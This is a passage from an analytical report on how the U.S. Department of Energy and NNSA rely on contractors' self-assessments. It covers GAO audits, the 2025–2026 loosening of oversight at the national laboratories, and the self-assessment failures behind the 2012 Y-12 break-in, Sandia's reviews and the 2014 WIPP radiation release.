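| Construction projects (one office did not know its mix) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile with the three-part test. All seven offices relied mainly on contractors' systems for business operations, including one that put its contractor's system in the lowest category, for processes that exist on paper but are not yet in use. The low risk of business operations might justify this. The reliance is harder to explain in construction, which no office called low-risk. Three offices relied mainly on contractors' systems there, but only one office in the survey rated such a system highly mature, so at least two of the three relied on systems they had not rated highly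 mature.

Three offices also relied mainly on the contractor for safeguards and security, although NNSA wanted direct checks for the most dangerous parts of that work. They may still have followed the policy, since GAO asked about security as a whole. GAO left past performance out of this comparison and did not use the comparison to judge whether any office had chosen the wrong mix of direct checks and reliance on the contractor.

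### How self-critical contractors were

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) used contractors' self-assessments in the ratings that helped determine their award fees. Those fees came to about $212 million out of a possible $277 million in fiscal year 2013, in 2014 dollars. NNSA did not explain how much weight officials should give the self-assessments or whether to check them against other data.

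Officials in five headquarters program offices told GAO that the self-assessments were not self-critical enough, and NNSA's annual evaluations contained the same criticism. Officials from three headquarters offices and one field office said contractors tended to play down their difficulties and exaggerate their accomplishments. These are opinions from the government's side of the contract, and GAO did not measure how often contractors did this, but the officials could compare the self-assessments with what they had seen themselves.

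Field office staff were less worried. Officials at three of the four field offices that GAO interviewed on this point said they were more likely than their headquarters colleagues to use contractors' information in ratings, because they had experience judging the contractors' systems. Staff at all four said they could verify the information by watching the work. This is a fair argument for trusting the information, but it applies much less in areas where federal staff have stopped watching the work.

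Headquarters officials often could not tell where the information they received had come from. One official who had once made the final decisions on contractors' annual ratings told GAO that he could not tell which evidence in the fee recommendations came from assurance systems. The people who had written the recommendations could not easily tell him either when he asked.

### The reviews NNSA dropped

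NNSA had planned to check the field offices' judgment through affirmation reviews. A federal team from headquarters and other field offices would visit a site to confirm that the contractor had a reliable assurance system and that the field office had chosen a suitable mix of oversight. According to a slide presentation by an NNSA official, *NNSA's Vision Line Oversight & Utilization of CAS* (Liddle, 2014), teams affirmed the Nevada site, Y-12 and Sandia National Laboratories in 2011, and no site failed.

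At Y-12, NNSA's reviewers gave the top rating to every element of federal oversight and to four of the five elements of the contractor's system. After the break-in the following year, NNSA concluded that its reviewers had focused too much on whether the required elements existed rather than whether they worked. It stopped the reviews and began a project to evaluate effectiveness instead, but never finished it. GAO criticized the agency for not replacing the reviews. Staff at several field offices said they would have liked headquarters to come and tell them whether they were doing the right things.

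The affirmation reviews are better evidence that NNSA's test is weak than the differences between rating scales are. Even a consistent scale will produce bad ratings if reviewers award points for having a procedure without checking what it has missed.

### What NNSA did about the recommendations

GAO recommended that NNSA:

- write full guidance on using contractors' information for oversight, including how to assess risk, maturity and past performance, and settle whether assurance systems had to cover mission work such as maintaining weapons;
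- work with the field offices to bring their procedures into line with that guidance;
- bring back some form of review of the field offices' oversight;
- explain how officials should use contractors' information in performance ratings;
- find out whether it had enough qualified staff.

NNSA agreed with all five recommendations and sent GAO a list of planned actions with dates. GAO now counts all five as implemented. NNSA replaced its 2011 policy letter in August 2016 and revised the new policy in October 2019 and December 2024. According to GAO, the December 2024 version, issued more than nine years after the audit, clarified that assurance systems cover mission work and described how NNSA will carry out the three assessments. NNSA's *Modification No. P00200* (2025) added that version to the Los Alamos contract. NNSA also uses the policy in deciding fees. Its *Performance Evaluation and Measurement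 Plan* (2025), which sets the fiscal year 2026 criteria for the contractor at Y-12, describes the evaluation as relying on the policy.

By October 2019 the field offices had generally adopted procedures consistent with the 2016 policy. NNSA also started peer reviews of field offices' oversight, visiting Nevada and Livermore in 2017 and the office responsible for Y-12 and the Pantex weapons plant in 2018. According to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), federal and contractor participants generally found these reviews useful. Their satisfaction is encouraging but is weak evidence that the reviews catch bad judgments, and one purpose of the reviews was to increase reliance on contractors' systems.

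NNSA commissioned two staffing studies and told its offices in October 2018 to draw up plans identifying the positions they needed. GAO closed the recommendation because NNSA had assessed its staffing needs. The closure does not show that NNSA had filled the positions.

### Why a good rating is hard to keep testing

Better guidance makes ratings more consistent, but tailored oversight is still circular. Federal staff can judge a contractor's system only by checking some of the work independently, and a good rating is their reason to check less. Each good rating can therefore leave them with less evidence for the next one.

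In the invented purchasing department, federal staff rechecked 40 randomly chosen purchases that the contractor had passed and found no errors. They could be 95 percent confident that errors affected no more than about 7 percent of all the purchases the contractor had passed. If they therefore recheck only ten the next year and again find no errors, the new sample on its own rules out only error rates above about 26 percent, with the same confidence. The field office would have a fair chance of missing it if the contractor's reviewers had become much worse.

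When DOE officials overrate a contractor's assurance system, the error tends to last, as it does when a contractor grades its own issues too leniently. The officials do fewer inspections, so they may not learn of the mistake until an outside reviewer or an accident reveals it.

In its 2008 directive, NNSA told site offices to rely on a contractor's assurance system only as far as their own documented evaluations justified. It suggested that they accompany the contractor's assessors, compare the contractor's results with those of NNSA or credible outsiders, and check whether the contractor had really solved problems found earlier. A field office that keeps making these checks at a steady rate, even after good results, will continue to learn whether its trust is deserved. This takes far less effort than full inspection but still requires people who understand the work.

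Sampling works best for common mistakes with modest consequences. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one item in a thousand is defective, an inspector would need to check about 3,000 items and find no defects. A single defect in a plutonium facility could also matter more than a hundred in purchasing. DOE therefore has good reason to keep minimum checks at nuclear facilities. According to GAO, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has questioned whether the weapons laboratories' assurance systems could ever develop enough to replace on-site inspection.

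Staff shortages make the problem worse. NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,972 in fiscal year 2010 to 1,587 in 2014, and only two of the seven field offices said that being able to rely more on contractors' information contributed to their own cuts. The others cited budgets, hiring freezes and people leaving. In 2013 all seven offices told headquarters that if they lost staff, they would compensate by relying more on contractors' information. Four said they would consider the risk of an activity before checking it less, but none mentioned the maturity of the contractor's system or the contractor's past performance, the other two parts of NNSA's test.

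Headquarters can rely on a field office's self-assessment just as the field office relies on the contractor's. In its guide for nuclear facilities, DOE advises headquarters and independent reviewers to use information from line oversight to adjust their checks of a field office, much as the field office adjusts its checks of the contractor. Under NNSA's 2008 directive, headquarters limited this reliance in nuclear safety by reviewing each site office every two years and looking directly at some of the contractor's work. In other areas, headquarters could judge a site office from the office's own self-assessments unless another rule required more. If the contractor missed a problem and the site office relied on the contractor's report, headquarters could conclude from the site office's account that oversight was working.

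## The case for less federal checking and the rules rewritten since 2025

If DOE can judge a contractor's self-assessment only by rechecking some of the work, an obvious remedy is to recheck more. The directors of the national laboratories, however, have argued for years that DOE already checks too much, and since March 2025 the department has acted on much of their argument.

### What checking costs a laboratory

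A federal review takes laboratory staff away from their regular work. They have to gather records beforehand and respond to the findings afterwards, and the engineers who know the equipment have to answer questions. If the field office, headquarters and an outside body all ask about the same ventilation system, the third visit will take up about as much staff time as the first, but DOE will probably learn less from it. An official in Washington who approves the design of an office building in Tennessee is also unlikely to know anything about it that the laboratory's engineers don't.

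Detailed federal direction can also make it unclear who is responsible. John Wagner, who directs Idaho National Laboratory and chairs the laboratory directors' council, said that DOE originally told its contractors what it wanted done, set a budget and limits, and left the method to them (Zhang, 2025, *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs*). He said requirements about method then "started creeping in", some for good reasons that no longer apply. When DOE prescribes the method and the result is bad, the contractor can reply that it followed instructions, an excuse it would not have if it had chosen the method itself. This may be the best argument for relying on contractors, because it applies to safety as much as to cost.

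A decade earlier, two panels created by Congress had argued for greater reliance on contractors. One, led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies, reported in 2014 on the governance of the nuclear weapons enterprise. The other, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, reported in 2015.

The directors' evidence on cost is thin. All 17 had signed a letter of proposals that DOE headquarters had requested. DOE adopted several of the proposals and then published praise from 15 of the directors. Thom Mason of Los Alamos predicted savings of tens of millions of dollars on construction there. Kimberly Sawyer of the Jefferson laboratory in Virginia said looser pay rules could cut the time needed to bring in key staff by up to 40 percent. Wagner said the directors had decided that for projects under roughly $300 million, the cost of DOE's review process "wasn't worth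 the benefit".

These forecasts come from people who stood to gain from the change, and Zhang reports no before-and-after comparison to support them. They could still be right, since directors see at first hand how long projects wait for signatures. But directors seldom see the mistakes that reviews prevent, so they are likely to undervalue reviews even when they are being honest.

They did not ask DOE to stop checking. Wagner thought the extra approvals made sense for very big, complicated projects, such as a new neutron source, and objected to them mainly for routine ones.

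### Secretary Wright's memorandum

Energy Secretary Chris Wright answered the directors on March 21, 2025, in *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (Wright, 2025), which ordered changes to construction, worker safety and pay. Most of the changes moved a decision or a check from DOE to the laboratory, which leaves DOE more dependent on the laboratory's own controls. Wright did not mention contractor assurance systems.

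The largest change concerned construction. Wright raised the limit for delegating authority over laboratory projects from $50 million to $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, DOE would require independent reviews only at specific decision points, as long as the project kept going well. Projects above $1 billion would stay under the full requirements.

Wright extended a worker safety framework called "OSHA-Plus", which NNSA already used for construction work by subcontractors. It gives laboratories a more flexible way to meet DOE's worker safety regulation. Wagner told Zhang that ordinary building firms don't know DOE's additional requirements, so they are less inclined to bid. Mason expected more bidders and lower prices. The laboratory contractor still has to monitor its subcontractors' work, and safety will depend more on its own inspectors if the new bidders have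 never worked at a DOE site.

Wright also told DOE to drop contract requirements on pay unless the law or the monitoring of pension liabilities made them necessary, but to keep annual audits. He asked only for an assessment of removing construction labor agreements from laboratory contracts, including the risk of strikes.

### Laboratory directors as project approvers

DOE takes a large construction project through a series of "critical decisions" (CDs). According to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* (July 2026), DOE chooses a preferred option at CD-1, fixes the scope, cost and completion date at CD-2, allows construction to start at CD-3, and approves completion or the start of operations at CD-4. At each stage, one official decides whether the project may continue. Under the project management order that GAO examined, that official was normally a senior person at headquarters for projects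 above $50 million, and an under secretary for those from $100 million up to $750 million, though both could delegate.

In April 2025 DOE's Office of Science gave this authority to the laboratory directors for 20 projects at nine laboratories. The projects include a $31 million modernization at Ames in Iowa and a $272 million accelerator upgrade at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Office of Nuclear Energy did the same for two projects at Idaho. A laboratory director works for the contractor, so at these laboratories the contractor now decides whether its own project is ready to be built.

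NNSA does not plan to make the same change. Its lawyers advised that approving projects is an inherently governmental function, which the agency cannot delegate to anyone outside the federal government. Los Alamos is an NNSA laboratory, so Mason, who had praised the memorandum, did not gain the authority that his counterparts at Office of Science laboratories received. The Office of Science and NNSA, both part of the department, have thus acted on opposite views of what they may delegate. GAO reported the legal advice but did not say whether it was right.

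The Office of Science told GAO that the laboratory directors had already been approving the same documents before federal officials saw them, which made the federal approval look redundant. It probably was most of the time, but a second approver is most useful when the first wants the project too much, and directors have strong reasons to want new buildings for their own laboratories.

The office kept authority over eight projects below the limit, for reasons that included too few staff at the laboratory, poor performance so far, technical complexity and nuclear hazards. DOE must still receive progress reports on the delegated projects, and the office can take the authority back if a project has continuing problems. This is close to how tailored oversight is supposed to work, with DOE basing how much it delegates on the hazard and the contractor's record.

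### What independent reviews had been catching

The top Democrats on the congressional panels that fund DOE, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, had asked GAO to look into the memorandum. Zhang reported that they cited DOE's own tracking, in which 53 percent of its project portfolio, worth more than $24 billion, was missing its cost or schedule targets. The figure shows that DOE has trouble with construction, but those projects went wrong under the old reviews, so a critic of the reviews could cite it too.

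GAO had better evidence, most of it about peer reviews. In a peer review, experts from outside the project team examine whether a project's design, cost and schedule still make sense. DOE required these reviews at least once a year during construction for projects of $100 million or more. Officials told GAO that Wright's changes would end this requirement because peer reviews are not tied to particular decision points, but that whoever approves a project could still ask for one. Eight laboratory projects costing $300 million to $1 billion had approval to start construction, on schedules of about five to almost twelve years, so each could lose many reviews.

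GAO found in 2008 that frequent peer reviews had helped the Office of Science catch problems before they affected cost or schedule. In 2009, GAO took the office off its list of high-risk programs because the office's projects were turning out better. That record is a reason to give the office more discretion, but the reviews helped produce it.

NNSA's Uranium Processing Facility went much worse. When the agency analyzed why it had learned so late about large cost increases and delays there, it partly blamed poor oversight of the contractor and unreliable performance data. Wright's changes would not have applied to the facility because it is too expensive, but a contractor can supply bad data on a project of any size, and an outside expert who visits the site might notice.

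Whatever DOE decides, the law requires an independent cost estimate for a project above $100 million before DOE can set the project's budget and again before construction starts. NNSA has also made construction a separate goal in its annual ratings of contractors, so that overruns will affect their fees more directly. This fits the directors' argument that DOE should judge results without dictating methods, but the rating comes after the money, most of it the government's, has been spent.

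Nobody knows yet whether the changes save anything. Office of Science officials told GAO that they had not estimated the savings and did not plan to. GAO recommended that DOE and NNSA set specific goals and measure progress toward them. DOE agreed and promised to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones of similar scope and complexity by September 30, 2027.

That comparison will be hard to interpret. The Office of Science delegated the projects it trusted and held back troubled ones, so the delegated projects should do better regardless of who approves them. By January 2026, 15 of the 20 had started construction and another had finished, so many of the decisions that shaped their costs were probably made before the directors took over. DOE also plans to use performance data that the project teams report themselves.

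### A separate order for nuclear energy sites

In August 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) issued an oversight order, NE O 226.1, for facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy, whose main laboratory is Idaho National Laboratory. At those facilities it replaces the department-wide Order 226.1B. DOE kept most of the old text, including the six required elements of an assurance system, the steps for serious findings, and the provisions on tailoring federal oversight. The table shows the main differences between the two orders.

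| Subject | Order 226.1B | NE O 226.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's description of its assurance system | The contractor must submit it for DOE's review and approval | The contractor should submit it for DOE's review |
| Significant changes to the system | The contractor must notify DOE first | No duty to notify |
| Head of the field office | Approves the first description and assesses how well the system works | Assesses how well the system works |
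| Central Technical Authorities | Review whether DOE has enough qualified nuclear safety staff, and assess its oversight of high-consequence work | Not mentioned |
| Qualification standards for federal overseers | Headquarters and field staff | Field staff |
| Putting the contractor requirements into contracts | As soon as practical, within six months at most | As soon as practical |
| Equivalent standards or clauses in place of DOE's text | Allowed | Not mentioned |
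| Requests for exemptions | DOE's safety office at headquarters consults on them | A Nuclear Energy safety official rules on them within 14 days |

Approval applied only to the first version of a description, so its loss matters mainly for new contractors and new sites. At an established laboratory, the end of advance notice is the bigger change.

Suppose the invented laboratory with the overdue oxygen alarm rewrites its grading scale so that a late calibration can no longer count as a serious issue. Under Order 226.1B, it would have to tell DOE before making a change that significant, but under NE O 226.1 it would not. Federal officials might then first notice a fall in the number of serious issues, which would look like an improvement. They could still discover the change, because the contractor must keep its assurance data available and the field office must assess the system, but someone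 would have to check the scale as well as the totals.

The omission of the Central Technical Authorities is also relevant to DOE's reliance on laboratory self-assessment, because their staffing reviews help DOE keep people who can judge an assurance system. The authorities may have similar duties under other rules.

The new order is stricter in one respect. It omits the option, which Berkeley Lab's contract relies on, of replacing DOE's contractor requirements with an equivalent standard or clause. In a companion order, the Department of Energy (2025) also still requires its Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is outside the chain of command, to evaluate contractors' assurance systems at Nuclear Energy sites.

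DOE does not explain in the order why it dropped approval and notice, but it hints at a reason in the accompanying policy, where it says contractors "should responsibly oversee their own work" and reliably report unexpected bad outcomes. That expectation is reasonable, but DOE has given up one of its ways of learning whether a contractor can meet it.

### Fermilab's contract without Order 226.1B

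Modification 029 removed Order 226.1B from Fermilab's contract in the same month, on August 19, 2025, according to the laboratory's current list of directives, which gives no reason. The order was still on the list that Fermilab (2025) published that January. Fermilab belongs to the Office of Science, which the Nuclear Energy order does not cover, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The most likely explanation is that the order had become redundant. Clause H.3 of Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* still requires an assurance system, DOE's approval of its first description, and advance notice of significant changes, in nearly the same words as Berkeley Lab's clause H.30.

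Fermilab therefore kept the approval and notice requirements that the Office of Nuclear Energy dropped. It lost the order's rules on grading issues and following up serious ones, which Nuclear Energy sites kept. H.3 omits those rules, as does H.30. Fermilab may well continue to grade and follow up issues under its own procedures, as Berkeley Lab does, but Order 226.1B no longer requires it to.

At least two other Office of Science laboratories work without Order 226.1B. Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York, did not have it on its October 2025 directives list. The contract change that updated the list did not remove the order, so either an earlier change did or it was never listed. Berkeley Lab had been without it since at least 2021. Fermilab therefore looks more like a laboratory matching existing practice elsewhere than the start of a new policy. DOE officials at the Fermilab site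 are still bound by the order's federal requirements.

### The directives revised in August 2026

DOE made its broadest changes on August 5, 2026, and announced them eight days later. According to Berkeley Lab, the first phase of the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative, previously called Project Velocity, revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in the laboratory's contract.

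Laboratory leaders helped choose the changes. They already had a place in the process, because the Department of Energy's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024) allows a senior representative of the directors' council to sit as an advisory member on the board that oversees directives. People who have to follow a rule can easily see which parts waste their time, but it is harder for them to judge how much DOE needs a report they find tedious to write.

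Order 226.1B seems not to have been cancelled. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), one of the orders dated August 5, cites the "current version" of Order 226.1 as the rule on line oversight and assurance systems. DOE is unlikely to have cited an order it had just cancelled, though it could have revised it.

Fermilab's August 2026 contract modification adds 25 revised orders, on subjects including facility safety, quality assurance and official travel, and replaces six security orders with one. The 25 include a new version of the project management order, which DOE issued less than three weeks after GAO published its report on the subject. DOE officials had told GAO in March that work on that revision was on hold.

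The same modification removes four cancelled orders. They covered environment, safety and health reporting; the reporting of "occurrences", such as accidents; technical standards; and differing professional opinions on technical safety questions. The last of these gave an engineer who disagreed with a safety decision a formal way to say so.

The two reporting orders matter most for DOE's reliance on laboratory self-assessment. At Berkeley Lab, they were among the directives that made up for what H.30 leaves out. DOE may have moved some of these duties into other directives, but the only explanation in Fermilab's modification is "Cancelled Directive". If DOE did not move them, it will depend more on contractors' assurance systems and its own site staff to learn of problems. Fermilab's contract still includes the orders on accident investigations and employee concerns.

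### What DOE means by unchanged standards

DOE maintains that none of this weakens safety. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) describes the old requirements as outdated and duplicative, and promises to maintain "rigorous safety and security standards" and strong oversight. Berkeley Lab told its staff that modernization meant applying the requirements in a smarter way, without weakening the commitment to safety management.

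This argument has some merit. DOE cannot repeal the federal regulations on nuclear safety, radiation protection and worker safety by rewriting an order. The University of California lists all three alongside the directives in Berkeley Lab's contract. Merging six security orders into one also need not weaken security, and staff may be more likely to read a single order.

A promise to leave safety standards unchanged does not address the objection that DOE is doing less to check whether laboratories meet them. DOE can hold a laboratory to the same ventilation rule as before while hearing less about whether the ventilation works. Several of the changes since 2025 reduce checking in this way, including the loss of advance notice at Nuclear Energy sites and the end of routine peer reviews on some construction projects.

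DOE also cited three decades of recommendations, including GAO's, about unnecessary complexity in its directives. In its July report, GAO instead described its record as more than 30 years of reporting on DOE's inadequate oversight of its contractors. Both accounts can be true, because a department can write too many rules and still do too little to check whether contractors follow them. Cutting the rules would improve oversight only if DOE spent the time saved on checking, and DOE has published no measure that would show whether it does.

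## What self-assessment missed before the Y-12 break-in and the WIPP release

NNSA had tried reducing its checks on contractors before, under its policy letter of February 2011. That same year it approved the assurance system at Y-12, a site in Tennessee. In July 2012 three protesters cut their way to a building there that holds weapons-grade uranium. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst inside the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), DOE's underground repository in New Mexico.

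Contractor assurance systems and federal overseers were in place before both incidents. At Y-12, the contractor and federal staff knew that much of the security equipment was broken. At Los Alamos, workers packed the drum that caused the WIPP release according to a written procedure containing a dangerous mistake that its reviewers had missed.

### Three fences at Y-12

Y-12 processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Its planned security spending for fiscal year 2012 was about $150 million. B&W Technical Services Y-12 ran the plant and its security equipment, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA.

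Early on July 28, 2012, the protesters cut through three fences around the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility and defaced the building. The alarms worked, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), but the guards responded badly. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another, who was operating a camera with the protesters in view, did not notice them. Officers who heard hammering on the wall took it for maintenance work. The first guard to drive up saw the protesters only when they approached the vehicle to surrender.

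An assurance system is supposed to keep security equipment working, even though it can't stop a guard from misreading a screen. With working equipment, the guards at Y-12 would have had a better chance of detecting the break-in.

### What was broken and who knew

A fixed camera covering the spot where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 graded its cameras "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait. The Pantex plant in Texas, also an NNSA site, graded its cameras "critical", and DOE required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. NNSA's own policy set no repair time. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first told investigators that critical items had to be fixed within five to ten days, then acknowledged that this was only a goal. Y-12 regraded the cameras as critical within a day of the break-in, so it evidently could have done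 so earlier.

Staff had also missed a broken security feature, which the Inspector General did not describe. When they tested security devices, they checked for a signal but not whether every feature worked. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew when the feature had stopped working. If it had worked, it would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone.

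The backlog of repairs was known. Contractor officials said that the workers who maintained the old equipment were also installing new equipment for an $85 million security upgrade, with no additional staff. The officials had an obvious reason to blame the budget, but their explanation is plausible because a maintenance crew given both jobs would usually fall behind on one.

While a device was broken, Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to look when an alarm went off. That is sensible for a day or two, but the site also had trouble with false alarms, and a guard who has checked many of them may be slow to respond to the next alarm. A senior security official at NNSA headquarters thought the false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures might have made the guards complacent. The guards also said nobody told them at the start of a shift which devices were broken.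 They often found out when they tried to use one, so guards who were supposed to make up for a broken camera might not have known it was broken.

Every day, both the contractor and federal officials received a list of all degraded equipment. Neither worked out whether the failures, taken together, left part of the site exposed. A guard can compensate for one broken camera, but can't cover for four along the same fence at once. DOE's 2011 order asked contractors to consider deficiencies collectively for this kind of reason.

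B&W also set aside warnings about the upgrade itself. The guard company raised many concerns about the new equipment and recommended delaying some of it. A working group from both contractors judged a number of these issues significant for security. B&W's project manager, who was responsible for delivering the upgrade, decided that many of them did not affect the protection of nuclear material and could wait as "enhancements". The manager could not tell investigators how many B&W had dealt with by the time of the break-in.

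### How the reports to headquarters stayed positive

From at least 2010, NNSA's site office told headquarters in quarterly reports that Y-12's security systems and guards were performing well. Senior NNSA officials told the Inspector General that the site office based these reports on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA then used the reports when it gave the contractors high ratings for security. An official in Washington could therefore have taken the self-assessments, the federal reports and the ratings as three independent favorable opinions, when all three relied mostly on the contractors' own assessment.

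Headquarters did have one review of its own. In May 2012, DOE's independent oversight office, then called the Office of Health, Safety and Security, reported that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. NNSA cited this result in its defense. The Inspector General did not dispute it but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarms. The alarms did go off on the night of the break-in, but nearly everything that was supposed to happen next failed.

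When investigators asked federal officials at Y-12 why they had not pressed the contractor to clear the backlog, the officials said they could no longer intervene now that NNSA had adopted its contractor assurance system. They believed they could not make the contractor repair a fault once it had identified the problem and put a compensatory measure in place. One said they had instructions to evaluate only whether contractors accomplished the mission, not "how" they worked. Another said that cost and risk could make some compensatory measures permanent substitutes for repair.

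NNSA's written policy, however, kept direct checks for high-risk work such as security. The officials may have misunderstood the policy, or someone above them may have told them something different. The inquiry seems to rely on two officials for the most specific of these statements, and both spoke within weeks of an embarrassing failure that they had reason to blame on headquarters. But others described the same attitude. An NNSA task force on security concluded after the break-in that the agency relied "overwhelmingly" on federal staff reviewing data from contractors instead of assessing performance itself.

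NNSA agreed to carry out all eight of the Inspector General's recommendations, which included checking the accuracy and completeness of contractors' information and clarifying the local federal office's authority. NNSA also moved the guard contract under B&W, so that one company would be responsible for both guards and equipment, and ordered B&W to explain why it should not lose its own contract.

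### The Inspector General's wider audit

The Inspector General had been auditing NNSA's approach to contractors for a year and a half when the break-in happened. The audit ran from January 2011 to December 2012, with work at NNSA headquarters, Los Alamos, Sandia and the Nevada site. The findings on Y-12 came mainly from the earlier inquiry.

After at least five years of effort, NNSA and its contractors still did not have fully working assurance systems, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013). Federal staff at the sites described their role as "eyes on, hands off", meaning that they could see problems but felt unable to act on them. Senior managers were not getting clear reports of problems at the sites, and contractors' self-assessments had overlooked safety weaknesses that independent reviewers later found.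 A headquarters official nevertheless told the auditors that the systems at Y-12 and Sandia were "highly performing".

Some results were better. The auditors found no material problems with the assurance system in Nevada, and NNSA had not affirmed the system at Los Alamos, which was not yet developed enough to be affirmed.

When NNSA affirmed Y-12's system in June 2011, its reviewers recommended that the contractor better track whether the process changes it made based on experience were improving operations. The Inspector General argued that if Y-12 had applied this advice to its equipment backlog, it might have reduced a major cause of the breach. That seems to give the reviewers too much credit, because the audit describes their advice as being about monitoring process changes in general, which a manager could have done conscientiously without repairing any cameras.

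### Sandia's 240 self-assessments

At Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, the self-assessments themselves were flawed. Since 2006, managers had carried out 240 assessments of how well their own units followed DOE's safety management system. Only three led to a "significant" finding, which required a formal correction plan. Outside reviewers had been reporting numerous significant and repeated weaknesses in the same area since 2005.

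Three in 240 is a little over 1 percent. The two sets of reviews are not fully comparable, because outside reviewers may have picked more troubled areas or applied a stricter standard. But chance is unlikely to explain why outsiders kept finding the same serious weaknesses while insiders almost never did. Sandia had not given its managers the tools or training to assess their units properly, and the Inspector General did not accuse them of hiding anything.

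The federal site office was poorly placed to notice problems at Sandia. It had no specific metrics for rating how well the lab's line managers carried out key safety controls, even though evaluations had found significant and persistent weaknesses there.

NNSA's reviewers assessed Sandia more accurately than Y-12. In March 2012 they found that Sandia's assurance system only partially met expectations and called its assessment process "not mature", citing results that varied too much from year to year. They recommended training staff in the assessment tools and then checking whether new tools had worked. Sandia planned to finish those corrections by February 2013, the month the Inspector General published the audit.

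### Fees, deadlines and NNSA's reply

NNSA had not explained how the measures in a contractor's assurance system related to those it used to set the contractor's fee. At one site where the auditors tested this, several of the contractor's measures related to a single measure in the fee plan, but neither the contractor nor the site office had defined how they would be used. The Inspector General wanted a clear link between the two sets of measures, so that contractors would earn more for good performance and less for bad.

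A clear link would make the ratings easier to understand, but the contractor would also gain more from flattering figures, so federal staff would have more reason to check them.

NNSA also had no formal long-term schedule for getting the systems to work. Officials had aimed to have them working by the end of fiscal year 2013, but by December 2012 one official expected it to take until 2014.

The Inspector General made five suggestions:

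- clarify what contractors, field staff and headquarters were each responsible for;
- set up effective communication between the sites and senior managers;
- require effective self-assessments;
- set long-term milestones for the new management processes;
- link the measures in assurance systems to those in the fee plans.

NNSA's management generally agreed with the conclusions and accepted the suggestions. It said it had to keep reforming and developing both the assurance systems and federal oversight of them. It had already decided to overhaul its 2011 policy, partly by adopting ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. GAO found in its 2015 audit that much of the promised guidance was still missing years later.

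The audit gives strong evidence that assurance systems could fail badly at important sites, but weaker evidence of how often they did. Its two worst examples came from earlier investigations, and the Inspector General had opened the Y-12 inquiry because of the break-in.

### The wrong absorbent at Los Alamos

WIPP is a set of rooms cut into a salt bed about 2,150 feet underground, where DOE buries waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. On the night of February 14, 2014, an air monitor in the repository set off a high-radiation alarm. A small amount of radioactive material escaped to the surface. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the monitoring data and concluded that the release did not pose a public health concern. The accident was still expensive because DOE buried no more waste at WIPP for almost three years.

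The drum contained nitrate salts left over from plutonium work at Los Alamos. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire, so they are dangerous next to anything that burns. The repository does not accept free liquid, so packers mixed damp salts with an absorbent. Technical specialists had advised using an inorganic absorbent that won't burn, such as zeolite or clay cat litter. But when Los Alamos revised its packing procedure in 2012, it told workers to use an organic absorbent, and they used cat litter made from wheat. DOE's accident investigation board concluded that the contents of the drum reacted, heated up and broke it open.

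Several reviews should have caught the mistake, starting with the laboratory's own check of the revised procedure. A reviewer who knew chemistry could have spotted it fairly easily by comparing the new wording with the specialists' advice. The investigators blamed the laboratory's weak process for writing, reviewing and changing procedures. Once the procedure was approved, workers would have done well in a self-assessment that covered only whether they were following it.

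There was another chance to catch the problem when some of the subcontractor's workers saw the waste foaming and giving off smoke as they processed it. Supervisors treated this as something to wait out, and the work went on. A contractor's system for worker feedback is supposed to pick up such observations, because a foaming drum is evidence that the procedure may be wrong even when everyone is following it.

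Before a drum could go to WIPP, a certification program run by the repository's contractor had to confirm that the waste was acceptable. A different company did this check, but it relied heavily on records of what was in the waste, supplemented by measurements and X-rays. An X-ray can reveal liquid in a drum but is unlikely to show whether the absorbent is clay cat litter or an organic litter made from wheat. The program did not recognize the switch to organic litter as a hazard, and Los Alamos packed hundreds of drums with it.

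The investigators also faulted two federal field offices. NNSA's Los Alamos office, which oversaw the laboratory, had not made sure that the laboratory was controlling its waste work properly. DOE's Carlsbad office, which oversaw WIPP and the certification program, had not made sure that the program would catch what the laboratory missed.

Los Alamos was also trying to remove a large quantity of waste by a June 2014 deadline agreed with the state. It is hard to say how much the deadline contributed, but stopping to investigate foam would have risked missing it, which mattered to both the contractor and the federal officials who wanted the waste gone.

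Nine days before the release, a truck caught fire underground at WIPP. DOE's investigators judged that the WIPP contractor's assurance system and the Carlsbad office's oversight were both ineffective, and found problems with how people recognized and dealt with impaired safety equipment. These problems resemble those at Y-12, where people had also become used to working around broken equipment, although they did not cause the drum to burst.

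### Not found, graded too low, or not fixed

An assurance system can fail because nobody finds a problem, because someone finds it but grades it too low, or because everyone agrees it is serious and still doesn't fix it. Each failure has a different remedy. Finding a missed problem takes someone who will look in a new way, and correcting a low grade takes a second opinion from a person who won't have to pay for the repair. When a known problem isn't getting fixed, more assessment won't help much, and someone needs the money and authority to fix it.

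| Problem | Kind of failure | Who knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Dead detection feature at Y-12 | Not found | Apparently nobody |
| Fixed camera out for six months at Y-12 | Graded too low | Probably both contractor and federal staff, from the daily list |
| Guards' concerns about the security upgrade at Y-12 | Graded too low | Both contractors |
| Repair backlog at Y-12 | Not fixed | Contractor and federal staff |
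| Safety weaknesses at Sandia | Not found by managers | Outside reviewers |
| Organic absorbent at Los Alamos | Not found | Packers knew what they were adding, but apparently not the danger |
| Foam and smoke at Los Alamos | Graded too low | Workers and supervisors |

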